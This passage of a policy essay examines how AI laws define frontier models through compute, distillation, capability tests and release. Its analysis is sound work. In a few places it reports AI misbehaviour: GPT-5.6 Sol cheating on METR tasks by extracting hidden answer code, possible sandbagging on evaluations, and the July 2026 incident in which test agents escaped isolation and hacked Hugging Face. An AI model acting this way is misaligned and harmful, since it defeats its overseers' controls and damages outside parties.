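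Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists other ways to derive a model from an existing one. Developers can store its parameters with less numerical precision (quantization), remove the parameters that matter least (pruning), or expand it into a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token (sparse upcycling). All three start from the existing model's parameters, whereas distillation needs only its outputs.

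The teacher's training compute matters because much of the student's capability comes from it. A student trained with the same number of operations and no teacher would usually be weaker. But there is no obvious way to divide the teacher's compute among its students. If a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and distills ten students from it, adding the full amount to each student's total would count the same training run ten times, while adding a tenth to each would make a student's legal status depend on how many others were distilled. A student may also have several teachers, or a teacher that was itself a student. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train it.

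### What counts towards the total

The state laws add the compute used for later training and other material modifications to that of the original run. In the EU, Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute from all activities before deployment that are meant to enhance a model's capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's interpretation of this rule. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

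| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Counts, including data the developer discards | No specific rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | No specific rule |
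| Training a separate model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning | Does not count | No specific rule |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Does not count | No specific rule |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the new one reuses | Counts | Counts when the developer modifies the earlier model |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | No specific rule |

Whether a law covers a model can depend on whether it counts training done after pre-training. Suppose a model used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It would fall short of a 10^26 threshold if only pre-training counted, but SB 53 counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. In the EU, it passes the 10^25 threshold either way. A developer that adds the reinforcement learning in stages could cross the SB 53 threshold with a routine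 update, months after first releasing the model.

The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the models that score attempts in reinforcement learning, even though these models strongly affect what the main model learns. OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Erben, Negele and colleagues had suggested a simpler starting point, counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters and then allowing specific exclusions. The Commission's general rule is broader because it includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but its list of exclusions narrows it.

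The guidelines also allow a developer to use any estimation method that it believes to be accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have taken 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

### A distilled model under the EU and state rules

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a student model by distilling a teacher model that took 2 × 10^26. In California, the teacher is a frontier model. The student used one-twentieth of the threshold, so it is not a frontier model unless distillation counts as modifying the teacher. That reading is strained, because the student is a new model with its own parameters.

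EU law seems at first to give the same answer, because 5 × 10^24 is half the EU threshold and the guidelines leave out the teacher's training. But they leave out only its *training*. During distillation the teacher also has to process text so that the student can learn from its outputs, and under the Commission's general rule this work appears to count, since it contributes to the student's capabilities. The amount can be surprisingly large. Training the student takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running the teacher takes about 2. If the teacher processes every token that the student trains on, then

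teacher's added compute ≈ student's compute × (teacher's parameters) / (3 × student's parameters)

If the teacher is 20 times the size of the student, this adds about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 3.8 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. If the teacher processes only a tenth of the tokens, the total is about 8.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The student's legal status thus depends on a technical choice that may have little effect on how dangerous the student is.

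The amount of compute counted for a small model also depends on how the developer makes it. If a developer prunes its own 2 × 10^26 FLOP teacher instead of distilling it, the small model reuses the teacher's parameters. The guidelines then appear to count the teacher's full training compute, so the pruned model starts at 20 times the EU threshold, even if it has the same abilities as a distilled one.

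### Modified models and the one-third test

Many companies adapt models that others trained, and the Commission did not want each of them to take on a developer's duties. Under its test, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than one-third of the original's training compute. On its general information page, the Commission says this happens only in "exceptional circumstances". If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to carry it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties.

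The test is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It applies only to companies other than the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer later does to the model, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, is part of the same model's lifecycle.

If a second company had carried out the 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in the earlier example, it would have used 37.5% of the original model's 8 × 10^25 and become a provider. With 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 31%, it would not have had a provider's duties. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is one-third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is an eighth of the limit that would apply in this example if the developer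 had published its compute.

The Commission chose one-third because it expects that much extra compute to change a model significantly. Reinforcement learning results suggest that far less can be enough. R1-Zero's large gain took about one-fifth of the original compute, so a company that did the same to someone else's model would not become a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test today, calls the test mainly forward-looking, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

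The state laws have no minimum share like the EU's one-third test. Read literally, they could make a company a frontier developer if it lightly fine-tunes another company's model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, because the original run counts toward the total. The legislatures may not have intended this.

### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly had a law that explicitly covered distilled models. The original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how it also covered models distilled from them. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the distillation had to cost more than $5 million in compute. The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller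 one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

The clause might not have covered the student in the example above. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, training the student would cost $3.5 million, which is below the minimum. If the compute the teacher used to process all the text also counted, the cost would be about $27 million. Someone would also have had to decide whether the student's capabilities were "similar" to the teacher's. The act's main duties fell only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. The clause would therefore mostly have covered smaller models from companies already in scope, rather than models that start-ups distilled from another company's model.

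New York's governor negotiated an amendment to the act with lawmakers, who introduced it less than three weeks after she signed the original, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act adopted California's definition, dropping both the distillation clause and the cost condition. Maldonado notes that a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives uses the same definition. The amendment made New York's act more consistent with other American laws, but removed the only provision among them that treated a distilled model differently from one trained without a teacher.

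### The law on inference

Laws address compute used after training even less. Ansari surveyed the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary code of practice in September 2026, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The American state laws, which he didn't include, don't count inference by users toward their thresholds either.

No rule brings a model into scope because its developer or users spend a great deal of compute on its answers. The EU does count some inference, because generating synthetic data means running a trained model, but only when the data is used to train another model. Some duties do begin when a developer releases a model, such as the transparency report that SB 53 requires.

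### Possible repairs

A law could give some kinds of compute more weight than others. If an operation of reinforcement learning adds more capability than an operation of pre-training, the law could count it as five operations, say. The model with 8 × 10^25 of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would then count as 2.3 × 10^26. But nobody knows the right multiplier. It would presumably be high for mathematics and lower for tasks that a machine can't check, and it would depend on how good the underlying model already was. It would also change as methods improved, so lawmakers would have to update the multiplier as well as the threshold.

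A law could also count the compute used for inference, but a total over a model's lifetime would mostly measure the model's popularity. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it writes a billion such answers a day, it reaches 10^26 operations in 500 days, even if people use it only for recipes and homework. A user who has the same model spend 100 million tokens on each of 1,000 hard problems adds only 2 × 10^22 operations to the total.

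Counting the compute used for each answer would come closer to measuring capability, but developers do not fully control that compute. Users can run a model repeatedly and combine the results, and anyone who downloads an open model can set their own compute limits. A developer therefore would not know before release whether the law would cover its model. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 techniques he reviewed for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference rest on technology that large commercial providers already use. But he judges them ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills, and his ratings do not cover models that people run on their own hardware. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does.

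A law could avoid part of the problem by basing coverage on how well a model performs when it has a generous amount of compute for each answer. That would replace the compute count with a capability test, whose result depends on the settings the testers choose.

The most direct way to cover distilled models is to give the student the same legal status as its teacher. Nobody would then have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to attribute to the student. The student with 5 × 10^24 operations would be covered by every law that covers its teacher. If regulators published a list of covered models, the student's developer would only have to check whether its teacher was on it.

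A tiny model distilled from the same teacher to sort customer emails would also inherit the teacher's status. A minimum size would exclude it, but the EU's one-third test would set that minimum too high for distillation. One-third of the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations is about 6.7 × 10^25, and the student used only 2.5% of the teacher's compute. Distillation is attractive because it costs so much less than training the teacher. A minimum in dollars, like New York's, would exclude more students each year as computing became cheaper. Inherited status could also last too long, since the students of a 2026 frontier model may be unremarkable by 2029. The law would also have to settle whether those students' own students inherit the status.

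Inheritance would work better as a presumption that the developer can rebut. A student above a modest size would be in scope until its developer showed that it lacked the teacher's dangerous abilities. For a student that cost $3.5 million to train, the tests could be a substantial extra expense, and the developer would have to persuade the regulator that the tests would detect those abilities if the student had them.

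## Capability tests and benchmarks as the trigger

A law could cover models based on what they can do instead of how much compute was used to train them. A legislature worried about hacking could cover any model that can break into a standard test network, whether the developer trained it from scratch, distilled it from a larger one or let it run longer on each problem. More efficient training would not take such a model out of scope. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives this as the main advantage of defining models by capability, but warns that capabilities are far harder to measure than compute. The EU's AI Act lists benchmark results among the criteria for designating a model, but neither it nor the state laws set a score that brings a model into scope.

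To set a capability threshold, someone has to choose the tasks, get the model to perform as well as it can, score the results, decide which score brings a model under the law, and show that models with that score are dangerous. A different choice at any of these steps can change whether the law covers a given model.

### Tasks that models outgrow

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It *saturates* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first was on the original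 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. The corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Tests of dangerous abilities saturate too. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Astra scored only 42.4% on a second security test, ExploitGym. A regulator that had chosen ExploitGym could still measure progress, but it would have had to guess in advance which test would last.

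A test is saturated when models score at or near the maximum. It can still work as a legal trigger if the law aims at a fixed dangerous ability and the cut-off is in the right place, because a model that scores 100% is above the cut-off. It works less well for a law that aims at the most advanced models, because last year's model and this year's get the same score. The worst case is a test that saturates below the level of danger. For example, models now score near the maximum on written questions about planning a biological attack, but making a weapon takes much more than answering questions, so a regulator can't tell from the score how much more the model could do.

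The tasks can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about a sixth of the test, so a very capable model could miss a 90% cut-off because of bad marking. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up. A regulator could keep its tasks secret to prevent this, but then developers couldn't check whether the law covers them.

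Benchmarks also favour work that a machine can mark. METR, a non-profit evaluator, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A law that relied on such tasks would need human judges, whose verdicts developers could dispute, but leaving the tasks out would miss some of the abilities that matter most for automating research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

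### One model, two scores

A score also depends on the *harness*, the software that presents the tasks to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, published on the same day. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions.

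| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A law that covered models scoring above 80% would not cover Astra under the standard harness but would cover it under the other, regardless of reasoning effort.

OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier, while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

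ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. A law about danger should give more weight to results from the adapter, because a malicious user will choose whatever works best. But the regulator would then depend on each developer to build a good harness. OpenAI investigated its low score because it wanted a high one, whereas a developer that faced new legal duties for scoring above 80% would have good reason not to investigate.

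Even people with no stake in the result get these comparisons wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW, like many other outlets, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. A newer case is OpenAI's November 2026 comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks of a professional-work benchmark while Fable's covered only 113, and that the two models ran at different reasoning settings.

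Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that underperformed, for whatever reason, would look safer than it is. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but they may miss them.

### Counting the cheats

Scoring can matter as much as the harness. METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

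| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A legal threshold of 50 hours would exclude the model under the standard method but include it under the other two. The standard method makes sense for measuring ordinary software work, but a model that breaks into the marking system has shown some hacking skill, which lawmakers might want to count in a law on hacking.

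METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Part of the problem was a shortage of hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR instead concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

### From a score to expected harm

Even a reliable score does not measure how much damage a model could do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark trends suggest. But an attacker may need only one success in many attempts, so a model too unreliable for office work could still be dangerous.

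Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to bridge this gap with a model of expected harm. For each route of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They assume, for example, 80 million attempts a year to steal login details or take over accounts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. If AI raised the success rate to 11% and changed nothing else, it would add $8 billion. They add up the extra harm over all routes and multiply it by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

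One estimate puts the extra harm from cyberattacks at about $67.9 billion a year if the public has access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses a figure of $1 billion in damage. To stay below that figure, by that estimate, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

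These numbers are much weaker than they look. Most of the inputs, including the release factors, are the researchers' own assumptions, and the results are scaled to an estimate of global cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They also leave out any benefit from defenders using the same AI. About 73% of the extra harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, each far too small to meet SB 53's definition, which concerns a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge all this and make only one firm claim, that the extra harm from public access exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. The method is useful mainly because it lets readers see and dispute the assumptions and includes the conditions of release in the calculation.

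### A proposed threshold for hacking

The cyber threshold they propose does not depend on the dollar figures. It uses a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it completed all 32 in any of a fixed number of attempts, with a set harness and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The budget has to be fixed because success keeps rising as models get more tokens, with no plateau so far. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. (Both averaged about 22 steps, so a law that scored average progress would have rated them equal.)

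Anterola and colleagues express the rule as a lower confidence bound above zero, so that one noisy result does not trigger it. But under the statistical method they name, a single success puts the bound above zero, so one lucky run still triggers the rule. The number of attempts therefore becomes a policy choice, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

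This is still the most workable capability trigger available for any danger the laws mention. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the test, and a complete break-in is closer to the harm than a score on a set of questions. But the test will quickly become outdated. The researchers regard it as the lowest of several levels and want higher ones for finding unknown vulnerabilities and breaking into well-defended systems.

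### The missing biological data

The same method does not produce a usable threshold for biological weapons. An attacker must succeed at several stages, from planning to delivery, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an inexperienced group has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of completing the later stages, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A chatbot that made the planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 1%, because the laboratory and delivery stages would be as hard as before.

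Existing tests mostly measure the early stages, where the obstacle is a lack of information. On one test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52%, while experts average about 22%. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers every stage, leaves room for models to score higher, and has been validated by more than one organisation. They also cannot check their estimates against past events, because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. They warn that laboratory automation is already reducing the obstacles in the later stages.

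The closest thing to a full test is Anthropic's trials with human participants, which compare the plans people produce with and without a model's help. Plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. The newer model may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help. Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a biological threshold would look like, such as a doubling of the chance of success, with the gain coming from the later stages. That threshold would need stage-by-stage estimates, which experts have not yet produced.

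### Thresholds in the companies' own policies

Leading developers' safety policies already include capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording three companies used as of July 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from end to end |
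| Biological weapons (lower level) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Meaningful help to novices with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Automated AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

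These differences affect whether a model triggers requirements under its developer's policy. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the 32-step attack but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

Vague wording is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. The scores cover only written commitments, so the companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

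Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much room for argument a numerical threshold can leave. A company crosses it when AI progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's autumn 2026 estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the cut-off of 2. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

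Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy.

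Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor for all three companies, which a developer would cross if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They argue that this matches Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal pace for a year, because both produce twelve months of extra progress. But a developer could meet Anthropic's threshold without crossing the common floor. By their calculation, Anthropic's models improved at 2.66 times the trend in the 134 days up to Mythos Preview. A company could keep up that pace for years and gain far more than twelve extra months of progress without ever crossing the floor.

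A legislature could not simply use the companies' thresholds to set a law's scope, since each company would then write the rule that decides whether the law covers it. SB 53 avoids this by using compute and revenue to set its scope, and it penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

### The timing problem

A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, but can test the model only afterward. If the test alone determines whether the law applies, the developer has no legal duties during training, even though someone could already steal a partly trained copy. It also has none between the end of training and the test, even though its staff may already be using the model.

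Tests and reviews can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. If legal duties had depended on the review, they would have begun almost four months late.

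A law can shorten the delay by requiring tests at set points during training. It can also rely on expected performance, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did. A simple version would presume that a developer's next large model will be at least as capable as its last. A company whose current model meets the capability threshold would then take on duties as soon as it started training the next one. Neither rule would cover a newcomer whose first strong model is more capable than anyone expected, including the developer.

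### When a test can be the second stage

Most of these problems are easier to manage in a two-stage system. A cheap first filter triggers the duties that have to start early, and the capability test then determines which models need more expensive safeguards. The filter should be broad enough to miss few dangerous models. It could cover models above a fairly low compute threshold, models distilled from one already in scope, and models with high scores on a general benchmark.

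Automated tests are cheap enough for this. ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each of its Astra runs, which is at most 1.4% of the $3.5 million it would cost to train the distilled student in the earlier example. Trials with human participants are slower and probably cost far more, so a regulator would have to reserve them for a few models.

A success on a test should count for more than a failure. One complete break-in proves that the model can do it, but ten failures prove little, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten times in a row in about one case in eighteen. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of several models as below 5% after ten or fifteen failures, but it would take 59 failures in a row to rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence. A regulator can therefore bring a model into scope after a single success, but should release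 a model for a low score only after many attempts with a generous token budget and the best harness available.

The developer should not be the only one to run the test. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI did not use its review to change the conclusions, but cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator that grants exemptions would need testers who can publish or report results the developer dislikes.

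An exemption should also expire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an assessment misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to include the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. An exempted model would then need a new test after further reinforcement learning, or when someone finds a harness that makes it much more capable.

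Hacking tests come close to meeting these requirements, but biological tests do not, so a low score on a biological test is not enough to safely exempt a model from biological safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have faced the same uncertainty under their own policies. In 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 although it had no definitive evidence. A law could likewise require biological safeguards for every model that passes the first filter until better tests exist, but this would burden some harmless models.

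## Release and internal use as the trigger

A law can use compute and test scores to determine which models it covers, but it also has to specify when its duties begin. For most products, that is at the first sale. EU rules on toys, machinery and medical devices require the manufacturer to show that a product is safe before *placing it on the market*, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays.

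Using release as the trigger works well for ordinary goods. A dangerous toy can't hurt a child while it is still in the workshop, so a regulator loses little by waiting. The first sale also has a date that both sides can prove, and inventors can build and test prototypes without permission. The EU's AI Act takes the same approach. A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market, and the Act's definition of such a model excludes models still in research, development or prototyping.

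An AI model can do harm from inside the developer's data centre. It may reach other people's computers over a network, or staff may rely on it for work that it does badly or deceptively. The developer chooses when to release a model, and may never do so. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report by the news site Axios that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and that staff at leading companies are debating whether to release them. If the companies don't release them, a law that applies only on release won't cover these more capable models.

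### Partners, customers and published weights

Release also comes in degrees. A developer can share a model with a few partners, sell access to selected customers, open it to the public through its own servers, or publish the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download. The developer can monitor and withdraw a model that stays on its servers, but nobody can recall published weights. A duty that begins on the day of release therefore comes too late to do much about open weights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the British approach to AI safety.

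Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Releasing a model to a few partners therefore counts, unless the primary purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Suppose a bank tests an unreleased model for three months and sends back bug reports. The bank is both a customer and a tester, and the developer makes the first judgement about which role is primary. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to identify every use that might amount to deployment.

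### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in a supposedly isolated environment. It had reduced their safeguards so the tests would show their full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got around the isolation controls. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. California later alleged in court that about 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part over about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

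Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified the models involved only as a combination including GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also describes one of the two as not released to the public. But the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement on behalf of a 15-state coalition, describes OpenAI as "releasing" an experimental model that July. If public officials use "release" this loosely, a statute that depends on the word needs to define it carefully.

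### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's SB 53 was the only state law in force at the time. It requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

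There are two explanations of why this duty did not apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's explanation that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* also points to the high bar for reportable incidents. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, however, says that California's review of its AI safety laws attributes the problem to their reliance on the 10^26 line. The first explanation calls for changing the definition of an incident, while the second calls for changing the definition of a frontier model.

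*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises the four kinds of critical safety incident that the statute recognises.

| Kind of incident | The July 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
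| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, on any public account |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The third kind requires an injury, but otherwise describes what happened in July almost exactly. The fourth requires no injury, and the agents certainly subverted OpenAI's controls, but breaking through a technical barrier is not obviously a "deceptive technique". The statute also requires that the behaviour show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its tests to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply. A prosecutor could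 have argued that the fourth kind applied, but the state evidently read the definition more narrowly.

McCandlish's explanation describes a real gap in SB 53, which requires developers to report only incidents involving frontier models and merely encourages them to report incidents with other models. If both of the July models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even if someone had died. But outsiders do not know exactly which models took part, let alone their training compute, so nobody can show that the compute threshold excluded those models. On the state's reading, the injury requirement kept the incident outside the reporting duty regardless of training compute.

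The official response also fits the first explanation better. CalMatters reported that in September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting review would make any loss of control reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The press release on the review, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists three recommendations at the top. One is wider incident reporting, and none mentions the compute line. The review may well criticize that line too, but lowering it would not have made the July incident reportable.

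The definition fits poorly with the law's purpose. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), timely reports are meant to let the government respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a system for tracking "severe or high-risk events". An agent breaking out of a test and into another company is surely a high-risk event, but the state has no right to a report until the agent hurts someone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says California should make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

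The state turned instead to older law. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for violating the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. These laws have no compute threshold and apply whether or not a product has been released. But they mostly apply after damage has occurred, and a developer can't easily learn from them which precautions would be enough. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

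### Internal use under SB 53

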